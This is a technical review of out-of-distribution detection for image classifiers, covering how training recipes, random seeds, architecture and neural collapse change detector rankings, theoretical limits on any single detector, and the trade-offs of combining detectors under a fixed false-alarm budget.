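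Results for ReAct show how much a detector's performance can depend on details that a ranking leaves out. Using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, Zhang et al. measured an AUROC of 77.4% in the OpenOOD near-OOD tests, slightly better than the softmax baseline. Rozumnyi et al. also used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, but measured 54.5% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, more than 17 points below the baseline. The two tests used different OOD images and different network weights, because the groups had downloaded copies of ResNet-50 trained with different recipes.

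## Controlled experiments on what changes the ranking

Finding out how much of ReAct's poor result on Fi-ImageNet-1k came from the training recipe takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

A detector can rank high on one network and low on another for two reasons. The first is that the training recipe or the architecture may shape the features in a way that helps one detector's formula and harms another's. If so, repeating the training would give much the same ranking. The second is chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce different networks, and a detector may happen to do well on one of them. An engineer can choose a detector to suit the network if the difference comes from the recipe or architecture, but a difference due to chance only means that one measurement was not enough. An experiment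 with a single trained network per recipe cannot fully separate the two causes.

### Fifty-six training recipes for one architecture

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the ID data (ImageNet-1K) fixed and varied only the training. The training recipes for their 56 networks include the original one, adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network), many kinds of image augmentation, self-supervised learning, and newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. None of the networks had been optimized for OOD detection. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme and synthetic. They retuned the detectors' settings for every network on held-out ID and OOD images, so settings tuned for a different recipe are unlikely to explain a bad result.

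This gives 9,408 AUROC values. Analysis of variance divides the variation among such values into a share for each factor and each combination of factors.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Network and detector in combination | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Detector and OOD category in combination | 5.30% |
| Network and OOD category in combination | 3.39% |
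| All three in combination | 8.66% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The OOD category accounts for the largest share of the variation because some categories, especially near-OOD, are harder for most detectors. The interaction between network and detector accounts for 21.05%. If a recipe lowered every detector's AUROC by ten points, that change would count toward the network alone. If it instead lowered ReAct's AUROC by thirty points and left Gram's unchanged, the uneven part of the change would count as interaction. The detector alone accounts for only a third as much variation as the interaction, so it is hard to guess a detector's AUROC without knowing which network it runs on.

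These shares depend on the test data. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD datasets, the interaction's share rose to about a third of the variation, because most detectors perform poorly on near-OOD images and so differ less there. When they left out the far-OOD datasets, it fell to 16.51%.

This experiment has one network per recipe, so the interaction also includes chance variation between training runs. The remainder doesn't help measure that variation, because it comes from differences between OOD datasets in the same category, not from repeated training. I would not read the 21.05% as the effect of recipes alone.

 

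In this experiment, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at OOD detection only up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, though many researchers had assumed that the two improve together. Up to that accuracy, AUROC averaged over all detectors tended to rise (rank correlation 0.38), and most of the networks in this range were adversarially trained. Above it, average AUROC drifted slightly down (−0.08). That correlation is close to zero, but the most accurate of the 56 networks, at 80.92%, has an average AUROC of only 74.33%, one of the lowest.

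### Why MixUp upsets ReAct

SCALE has the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, compared with 6.54 for Gram, but SCALE's rank varies more. Krumpl and colleagues call SCALE and ReAct specialists because they do best on the original recipe and can be mediocre on others. They call Gram and fDBD generalists. (fDBD measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the average training features.) On average, Gram's AUROC is 1.74% lower than on the original recipe, and fDBD's is 2.17% lower.

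The contrast is clearest among training recipes that blend images. MixUp trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which discourages the network from being completely certain. All three raise accuracy. The last two columns below give the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

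| Recipe | Accuracy | Top-logit detector | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

With the original training recipe, ReAct lets through about half as many OOD images as the top-logit detector, but with the TorchVision 2 recipe it lets through more. Only the training differs between these rows, so neither the architecture nor the choice of test images can explain the reversal.

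ReAct relies on ID images producing even activations and OOD images producing spikes. Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern changes progressively from MixUp to CutMix to TorchVision 2. The feature vectors also become shorter and less spread out, and under TorchVision 2 the share of activations close to zero grows more than a hundredfold. Clipping high activations then separates ID from OOD images much less well. Nearest neighbors, relative Mahalanobis and Gram hold up better. They use distances or patterns of joint activity, which depend less on the size of individual activations.

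A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation and used SVHN as the OOD data. With affine augmentation (shifting, rotating and stretching the images), the energy detector had an AUROC of 91.97% and the softmax baseline 90.49%. With MixUp, energy fell to 29.08%, far worse than guessing, while the baseline stayed at 88.62%. Energy depends on the overall size of the logits, whereas softmax uses only the differences between them, so MixUp probably disturbed their overall size. The MixUp network was also a worse classifier here (89.41% accuracy against 94.76%), so this comparison is less clean than the one on ImageNet.

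### Counting only correctly classified images

A ranking can also change when the network and all the images stay the same. Krumpl and colleagues split the ID test images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then measured how well detectors distinguished each group from OOD images.

| Detector | Correctly classified ID images | Misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|
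| Softmax baseline | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbors | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| Gram | 89.67% | 89.66% |

These AUROCs are averaged over the networks and OOD categories. The softmax baseline is the best of the three on images the network classifies correctly and by far the worst on images it misclassifies. The baseline tends to flag hard ID images along with the OOD ones. Gram's score is almost unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

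Whether flagging a misclassified ID image is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a safe system should reject such images because the classifier's answer would be wrong. On a ResNet-50, with all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, they found the softmax baseline 27.54% worse than GradNorm by FPR95, the false-positive rate when 95% of ID images are accepted. When they changed only the ID set, counting just the correctly classified images, the baseline was 16.55% better.

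Zhu and colleagues tested 45 classifiers and found that some detectors almost failed on one classifier but were the best on another. They concluded that the choice of network should count as part of a detection method.

### Training the same network again

Szyc and colleagues looked for details that barely change accuracy but alter OOD detection. The simplest is the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the other random choices in training. They trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the ten networks and its spread, the highest value minus the lowest.

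| Detector | SVHN, average | SVHN, spread | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 85.77% | 3.28 | 85.87% | 1.34 |
| Top logit | 84.35% | 4.76 | 87.74% | 1.28 |
| Energy | 84.27% | 4.77 | 87.77% | 1.29 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30% | 23.01 | 63.94% | 21.53 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.84% | 50.02 | 64.27% | 24.13 |

On SVHN, the nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC ranged over 50 points across seeds. It was the best of seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another, so someone who trained only one network could have ranked it first or last.

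The CIFAR-100 results are much less worrying. Energy came first, the top logit second and the softmax baseline third with all ten seeds. The feature-based detectors' scores still varied by more than 20 points, but were never high enough to reach the top three.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to keep the classes on the correct sides of its boundaries, while a distance-based detector also depends on the shape of each class's cloud of features. The detector estimates that shape from about 5,000 images in roughly 2,000 dimensions. Retraining can change the clouds a great deal without moving any images across a boundary.

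This fits the ResNet results but not all their other results. They also trained BERT, a language model, eight times to sort news articles into three subjects, and used science and technology articles as the OOD data. In that experiment, the softmax baseline had a spread of 35.68 points and Mahalanobis only 8.27. On a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, energy had a spread of 17.98 points. So detectors that use the output are not reliably steadier than those that use features.

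Szyc and colleagues tracked the detectors from one training epoch to the next and found that AUROC on SVHN fluctuated enough to change the ranking long after accuracy had leveled off. Across a hundred random draws of 10,000 OOD images, AUROC varied by only about one point, so the instability comes from the trained networks rather than the choice of test images.

They also compared three public versions of ResNet adapted for CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 92.91%, 93.64% and 94.50%. On SVHN the top-logit detector had AUROCs of 70.13%, 80.05% and 88.99%. Changing the seed had changed this detector's AUROC by less than five points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a difference of almost nineteen. The winner also varied, with nearest neighbors best on two of the versions and another feature-based detector best on the third. That detector beat Mahalanobis by only 0.27 points, a lead that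 a new seed could easily reverse.

### How typical a fifty-point spread is

Later work confirmed the instability but found that its size depends heavily on the detector. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, five times on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy stayed between 74.25% and 74.46%. One detector they tested, RankFeat, removes the strongest single pattern from the network's feature matrix before computing a score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, RankFeat also accepted between 46.58% and 84.70% of the OOD images in one dataset, depending on the network. It beat the energy detector on one network and lost to it on two others.

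The softmax baseline varied far less. On iNaturalist, it accepted between 55.68% and 60.97% of the images as in-distribution. ODIN did better than the baseline in all twenty comparisons (five networks on four OOD datasets), so in these runs the seed changed only the size of its lead.

Fang and colleagues attribute the variation to the training objective, which measures error on ID data but does not constrain how the network responds to OOD data. Many different sets of weights achieve low ID error, so networks that agree on familiar images can respond quite differently to unfamiliar ones. Averaging the logits or features of several networks before applying a detector reduced the variation and improved detection. This approach combines several networks under one detector, rather than several detectors on one network.

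A spread of fifty points looks unusual. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) introduces a detector with an average AUROC of about 94% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and a standard deviation of only about 0.4 to 0.6 points across separately trained classifiers. That average covers several OOD datasets, so it may mask larger variation on one of them. When Szyc and colleagues themselves trained ten ResNets on different random splits of the CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbor detector varied by only 11.68 points on SVHN, although one would expect new training data to change a network at least as much as a new seed does.

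Variation between repeated training runs helps show whether a difference between recipes could be due to chance. The share of OOD images that ReAct let through rose by about 72 points from the original recipe to TorchVision 2, almost twice RankFeat's range over five seeds. It also rose at each step from MixUp to CutMix to TorchVision 2. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, even though each recipe had only one network. By contrast, ASH's lead over ReAct on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K near-OOD group is 0.8 points and comes from a single pretrained ResNet-50, so it could well disappear with another training run.

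Averaging over a few runs gives a reliable AUROC for some detectors but not for others. In the ten-seed experiment, the nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 14.89 points, so an average over three runs would have a standard error of about $14.89/\sqrt{3} \approx 8.6$ points. For energy on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.42 points, so the standard error would be about 0.24.

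### Which detectors lead on convolutional networks and transformers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the network, the training method and the ID dataset, using five seeds for each combination of network and training method. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch with three different methods, and fine-tuned a ViT that had been pretrained on a larger dataset. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet.

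The study compared 22 detectors and sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. Its main measure is the share of inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. It used statistical tests on the detectors' ranks to find the group that could not be distinguished from the best, and this group had 2.5 members on average. Reporting a group makes the results much less sensitive to a single lucky run than a table of first places would be.

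On VGG-13, the energy and top-logit detectors most often performed best on near-OOD data. As the OOD data became more distant, detectors based on feature geometry began to lead, especially fDBD and CTM. CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the weights of the closest class. The pattern was broadly the same under all three training methods.

The results differed for the ViT, where no family dominated on near-OOD data. On mid-OOD data, the best detector for three of the four ID datasets rebuilds the feature vector from the main patterns in the training features and scores the input by the error. On far-OOD data, ViM and a detector that uses only ViM's residual were among the leaders, along with pNML, which estimates how badly the classifier could be wrong about an input.

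These conclusions depend on how evaluators group the OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and two OOD groups, eight detectors tied for the lead on the ViT's far-OOD data. With three groups, one detector led on mid-OOD data and two others led on far-OOD data.

### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears in the last layer of a classifier after long training. The features of all training images in a class bunch tightly around the class average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart in angle. The last layer has one vector of weights per class, which points in the same direction as that class's average. Networks can show each of these properties to different degrees.

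One of their eight measures of collapse compares the weights with the class averages. Let $W$ hold the last layer's weights and $M$ the class averages, after subtracting the average of all features. The measure is

$$d = \left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\cos(W^\top, M)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and the cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. Perfect alignment gives 0, and no alignment gives 2. The averages for VGG-13 on the four ID datasets lie between 0.03 and 0.13, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.94 to 0.98. For the ViT they lie between 0.85 and 1.27, or cosines of about 0.37 to 0.57. VGG-13 is therefore strongly collapsed and the fine-tuned ViT only weakly.

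Collapse helps some formulas more than others. If an ID image's features lie almost exactly on its class average, and the class's weights point in the same direction, CTM gives a cosine close to 1. An OOD image whose features fall between the classes gets a lower cosine, so the two are easy to separate. This signal weakens if the weights and averages point in different directions. On CIFAR-100, where VGG-13's alignment is weakest, fDBD does well, perhaps because it measures distance to the decision boundaries and doesn't need the averages and weights to align.

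Feature length may explain why the best detectors on VGG-13 change with OOD distance. Energy and the top logit grow with the length of the feature vector, so an OOD image with an unusually long vector can look in-distribution even if the vector points in the wrong direction. CTM ignores length, and fDBD largely cancels it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe these mechanisms as exploratory and have not tested them directly.

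Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether geometry and detector rankings are related. For every pair of trained configurations, they computed how much the eight collapse measures differed and how much the detector rankings differed. They then used a Mantel test, which correlates the two sets of differences and compares the result with what random shuffling would produce. The correlation was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for VGG-13's three training methods and 0.70 for the ViT, so networks with similar geometry tend to have similar detector rankings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also use the measures to predict good detectors for new networks.

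Collapse and the detector rankings might both follow from how well a network has learned its task. With ID performance controlled for, the correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59. Three of the four remained statistically significant when the researchers also controlled for which ID dataset the network had learned. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the link, but it doesn't establish that collapse causes the rankings. The researchers propose a more direct experiment, which would train networks with controlled degrees of collapse and check whether the leading detectors change as expected.

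The comparison between VGG-13 and the ViT also does not show how much the architecture itself matters, because only the ViT had been pretrained on other data. Pretraining may have given it features for many classes that the later task never used, and OOD images can activate those features. Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbors, relative Mahalanobis and Gram again performed fairly well on these models, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse than on ResNets. Extra pretraining data cannot explain that difference, although the four ViTs were also trained with different recipes from the original ResNet-50.

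## What theory says about one detector and about several

Several proofs show that no detector works on all OOD data. Experiments can't establish this, because they show only that every detector tested so far loses somewhere. The proofs also cover detectors that combine several scores, so the case for combining depends on which OOD data turn up and on how differently the detectors fail.

### Two toy datasets

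Tajwar and colleagues use datasets of points in a plane to show that either of two sensible scores can outperform the other, depending on the data. One is the softmax baseline on a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line. The other is the distance to the nearest training point. Each dataset has two ID classes, and both methods classify every ID test point correctly.

In the first dataset, the ID classes are tight clusters of 100 points around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and 40 OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier's confidence rises with a point's distance from the boundary, which here runs about halfway between the clusters. The OOD points lie about three times as far from it as the ID points, so every OOD point gets a higher softmax probability than every ID point, and the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100%,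 because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest cluster center, while the clusters have a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each direction.

The second dataset has two sparse classes. One is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) plus six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8), and the other is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). Ten OOD points lie around (0, 0), closer to the boundary than any ID point, so the softmax baseline reaches 100%. But the OOD points are only about 1.1 units from the outliers, while neighboring points on the first ring are 1.7 units apart, and only half the ID points are used for training. Many ID test points are therefore farther from the nearest training point than the OOD points are, so the distance score gets 32.5%.

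POD, which changes the distance score's formula, reaches 100% on the second dataset because it averages the squared distances within each class, which reduces the effect of the outliers. It would also separate the first dataset perfectly, so these two examples alone do not rule out a single detector that wins everywhere.

Moving the OOD points to (8, 8), the empty center of the second ring, would create a third dataset that defeats POD. For a ring of radius $R$, the average squared distance to the ring's points is $R^2$ from the center but $2R^2$ from a point on the ring, or 6.25 and 12.5 here. POD would therefore rate the OOD points as more normal than the ring's own points, and its AUROC would fall to about 0%. The nearest-point score would do much better, since most ring points have a training neighbor closer than 2.5 units.

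### The best score depends on the OOD data

If an engineer knew the probability density of both kinds of data, the best possible score would be their ratio:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) implies that the best score for detecting OOD data is the ratio of its density to that of the in-distribution data. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, no other score has a higher detection rate at any false alarm rate, so none has a higher AUROC either. But nobody knows the density of the OOD data in advance, so every detector in effect relies on a guess about it.

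A detector's assumption about the OOD data is sometimes easy to identify. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that flagging inputs with a low ID density is optimal if the OOD data are spread uniformly, because the OOD density in the numerator of the likelihood ratio is then constant. Whether that assumption holds depends on the representation, since data that are uniform in one set of features are usually not uniform in another. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead starts from assumptions about the OOD distribution and derives ways to reshape a network's features, and different assumptions lead to different detectors.

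A one-dimensional example shows how much the guess matters. Suppose ID inputs have a single feature $x$ that follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The OOD inputs also follow a normal distribution that is centered at 3, centered at −3, or centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The likelihood ratio gives a different best score in each case. The table shows the AUROCs of these scores.

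| Score | OOD centered at 3 | OOD centered at −3 | OOD centered at 0 but wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | **98.3%** | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| $-x$ | 1.7% | **98.3%** | 50.0% |
| Distance of $x$ from zero | 96.7% | 96.7% | **79.5%** |

No score is best in every column, but the distance from zero is a good compromise because it loses only 1.6 points when the OOD data are shifted and never does badly. Engineers combine detectors in the hope of a similar compromise.

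### An OOD distribution that defeats any given score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for any score, there is an OOD distribution on which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is then 50%, the same as random guessing.

The proof constructs an OOD distribution that differs from the ID distribution but has exactly the same distribution of scores. Each score comes up as often as it does in the ID data, but the inputs with that score are mixed differently. For example, the OOD inputs with a score of 2 might be only a few of the possible inputs with that score, repeated over and over. This works whenever many different inputs share a score, which is bound to happen when a detector reduces thousands of pixels to one number.

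Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give an example in two dimensions. The ID points have two independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and the score is the exact ID density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. They make each OOD point from an ID point by flipping the sign of the second coordinate if the two coordinates have different signs. Every OOD point therefore has coordinates of the same sign, which is true of only half the ID points. But flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the origin, so the density score has the same distribution in both groups and cannot separate them.

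Knowing the ID density exactly does not guarantee the best detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a generative model of CIFAR-10 as the true ID distribution, so they knew its density exactly, and used photographs of celebrities as OOD data. Scoring images by the exact density gave an AUROC of 96%. Scoring them by the density from a second model, which fitted the ID data less well, gave 98%, because that model's errors happened to make the faces easier to tell apart from ID images.

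A serious objection to applying the theorem to real images is that its proof uses OOD distributions made up of inputs the ID distribution could also produce. Nobody expects the CIFAR-10 distribution to produce a house number. If the two kinds of data never overlap, the exact ID density is zero for every OOD input and can be used to detect them all. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect detector for house numbers.

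Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath accept this, and conclude that failures on such data come from errors in the estimated density, which can be very small. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly over a million possible inputs, and 100 other inputs are OOD. If a model wrongly moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to those 100 inputs, divided evenly among them, each gets a higher probability than any ID input, so the density score has an AUROC of 0%. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on ID data changes only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, which would be hard to notice in ordinary checks of the model's fit.

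### What a detector can learn from ID data

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether unlimited training data would solve the problem. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only ID examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must succeed for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the pairs are unrestricted.

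In the one-dimensional example, the best AUROC is 98.3% for OOD data centered at 3 and also for data centered at −3, but only 96.7% for an equal mixture of the two, so no single score reaches 98.3% on both. An algorithm that has only ID examples gets the same input in both cases and has to use one score for both. More ID data would not help. Fang, Li and colleagues prove in general that detection is learnable by AUROC only if mixing two kinds of OOD data causes no such loss.

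Fang, Li and colleagues show that even when ID and OOD data never overlap, OOD detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images. They conclude that researchers should design different algorithms for different situations and not expect a universal one.

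Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that non-overlapping data are not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector can be any rule and the number of examples it needs can vary between problems. They also prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm succeeds on every problem. But they find more cases in which detection is possible, and one of these closely resembles a detector that engineers already use.

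Suppose every OOD input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri propose to accept an input only if the training examples rule out its being OOD. If $\tau$ is known, this means accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbor detector. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the ID region.

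The guarantee requires the engineer to know $\tau$ and to measure distance in a space where the gap exists. That is plausible when the ID images are animals and the OOD images are digits, but much less so for near-OOD data, where the gap may be tiny or absent. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a gap if the ID and OOD data do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because benchmark data have such properties.

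### A combined score is still a score

The theorem by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath covers any function that turns an input into a number. A sum of scores, their maximum, a vote among detectors and the output of a trained combiner are all such functions, so every combined detector also fails on some OOD distribution.

Their sign-flipping example illustrates this. We could add two detectors to the density score, one that flags points whose first coordinate is far from zero and one that does the same for the second. Flipping a sign changes neither distance, so the three detectors together are still no better than guessing, whatever rule combines them. A detector that used the product of the coordinates would have an AUROC of 75%, but someone would have to think to include it.

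Combining scores changes which OOD data escape detection. OOD data can escape every possible combination of three scores only if they leave the joint distribution of all three unchanged, which is a stricter condition than leaving the distribution of one score unchanged. A particular combination can still miss OOD data that its individual scores would catch. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two scores that are independent and standard normal on ID data. If OOD data raise the first score by 1 and lower the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution as before. A detector that uses the sum, with a false alarm rate of 5%, then catches 5% of the OOD inputs.

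Magesh and colleagues instead test each score separately and flag an input if either test rejects it, with thresholds strict enough to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. The table compares the two rules for several kinds of OOD data under their model.

| What the OOD data do to the two scores | Sum of the scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one by 1, lower the other by 1 | 5% | 17% |
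| Raise one by 3, lower the other by 3 | 5% | 85% |
| Raise both by 1 | 41% | 32% |
| Make them always equal, with each one's own distribution unchanged | 12% | 5% |

Testing each score separately works better than summing them when the scores disagree, but summing works better when both rise a little. Magesh and colleagues write that separate tests guarantee a minimum quality of detection in this setting. The guarantee is useful only if at least one score rises noticeably. In the last row, neither score looks unusual by itself, so testing them one at a time is no better than guessing.

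### The argument for layers

Since no score is safe everywhere, some researchers borrow the idea of defense in depth from security engineering, where several layers of protection stand between a threat and its target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, all of them miss it with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Three independent layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.8%.

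Gursoy and Mansard (2026) argue in *TriScore* that a detector built around one signal has little backup when the data change without affecting that signal. In their tests, which altered images to change the classifier's answer, several strong detectors performed close to chance on at least one network, and the detectors that failed varied by network. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* that one unusual signal should be enough to reject an image, however normal the others look.

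The argument works only if the detectors miss different inputs, and there is good evidence that some do. When two detectors have the same false alarm rate and one catches 10% more of the inputs, at least 10% of the inputs must be ones that it catches and the other misses. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the two NegLabel lists at the same false alarm rate. Their results imply that at least 39% of the plant images were missed only by the version with lookalike names, and at least 16% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images only by the version with dictionary names.

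De la Jara and colleagues explain how such differences can arise in models like CLIP, which compare an image with the name of each class. They distinguish the level of the similarities, meaning how well the image matches its best class name, from their sharpness, meaning how far the best match exceeds the average. Adding the same amount to every similarity raises the level but leaves the sharpness unchanged, so neither quantity determines the other. A softmax score ignores any such uniform change. At the high temperature they consider, it reduces almost exactly to sharpness:

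$$\max_c p_c(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ell_c\right)$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the similarity to class $c$, $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is the temperature.

When the ID data were photographs of 200 bird species and the threshold accepted 95% of them, the softmax score accepted about 23% of OOD images, while a score based on the highest similarity accepted about 2%. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the softmax score did better, accepting 60.0% of OOD images compared with 72.7% for the similarity score. Using only one of these scores discards information that the other captures.

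The argument also requires that one alarm be enough, as it is when the system withholds its answer or has a person check the image whenever any detector fires. But under this rule each detector can add false alarms, so whether the extra detectors are worth having depends on how much harm those false alarms do.

### Three detectors and one false alarm budget

A simple model makes the cost visible. Suppose each detector's scores for ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and its scores for OOD inputs follow the same curve moved up by 2.49. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. An engineer runs three such detectors, whose scores are independent, and flags an input when any of them fires. The detection rate and the false alarm rate become

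$$1 - (1-0.80)^3 = 99.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-0.05)^3 = 14.3\%.$$

The rise in false alarms matters most when OOD inputs are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are OOD, the group catches 192 more of them than a single detector but raises about 92,500 more false alarms, or roughly 480 for each extra OOD input caught.

Comparing 99.2% with 80% is therefore unfair, because one detector could also catch more by lowering its threshold. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each of the three detectors can have a rate of at most $1 - 0.95^{1/3} \approx 1.7\%$, which requires a threshold of 2.12. Each then catches 64.3% of OOD inputs, and together they catch 95.4%, still well above the 80% that one detector catches.

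So far, all three detectors have responded to the OOD data, but the benchmark results suggest that often only some will. The table shows the detection rate when one, two or three of them respond and the others score OOD inputs like ID ones. It also includes a detector that adds the three scores. The total false alarm rate is 5% in every case.

| Detectors that respond | One detector, picked at random | Flag if any fires | Add the scores |
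|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 65.5% | 41.7% |

When only one detector responds, the group catches 65.5%, less than the 80% that this detector would catch alone. The other two add almost nothing except false alarms, and the useful detector needs a stricter threshold to make room for them. But the engineer doesn't know in advance which detector will respond, and picking one at random catches 30% on average. Under these assumptions, using a single detector is better only if the engineer is more than about 81% sure of picking the right one.

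The loss grows with the number of detectors that don't respond. If only one of ten responds, the group catches about 49%. De la Jara and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment. With 95% of ID images passing, their softmax score let through 42.6% of OOD images on average over five benchmarks. When they added channels of random noise and let any channel reject an image, the combination let through 54.1%. An extra channel has to carry information about the OOD data to make up for the false alarms it adds.

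Copies of the same detector are less harmful than noise. Three copies always fire together, so at a threshold of 2.12 they catch 64.3% with a total false alarm rate of 1.7%. An engineer who measures the whole group's false alarm rate on ID data will see that it is below the allowed rate, and can lower the threshold until the group catches 80% again, matching a single copy.

### Detectors that fail together

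Real detectors are rarely independent or identical. If two of them miss OOD inputs with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, the chance that both miss the same input is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula for layers of protection around language models. For two detectors that each miss 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% when $\rho = 0$, 12% when $\rho = 0.5$ and 20% when $\rho = 1$.

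Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks something that the first lets through, even if the correlation is high. This is true if the first layer keeps its threshold, but with a fixed false alarm budget, adding a second detector can reduce the number of OOD inputs caught. In the normal model, two detectors that share a 5% budget each miss 29.7% of OOD inputs when their thresholds are set assuming independent false alarms. If their misses have a correlation above about 0.53, the pair catches fewer OOD inputs than either detector would alone with the whole budget. If their false alarms also overlapped, the thresholds could be looser and the break-even correlation would be higher.

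Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, simply because some inputs are hard for both. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the chances that the detectors miss a particular input $x$, and suppose that they err independently on that input. Averaged over all OOD inputs, the joint miss rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_1(x)\,m_2(x)] = \mathbb{E}[m_1(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}(m_1(x), m_2(x)).$$

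For example, suppose each of two detectors misses 80% of a hard fifth of the inputs and 5% of the rest, or 20% overall. If the same fifth is hard for both, they jointly miss 13% of inputs, over three times the 4% that independence predicts. If a different fifth is hard for each, they jointly miss only 1.75%. Detectors with different weaknesses can therefore jointly miss fewer inputs than independent ones.

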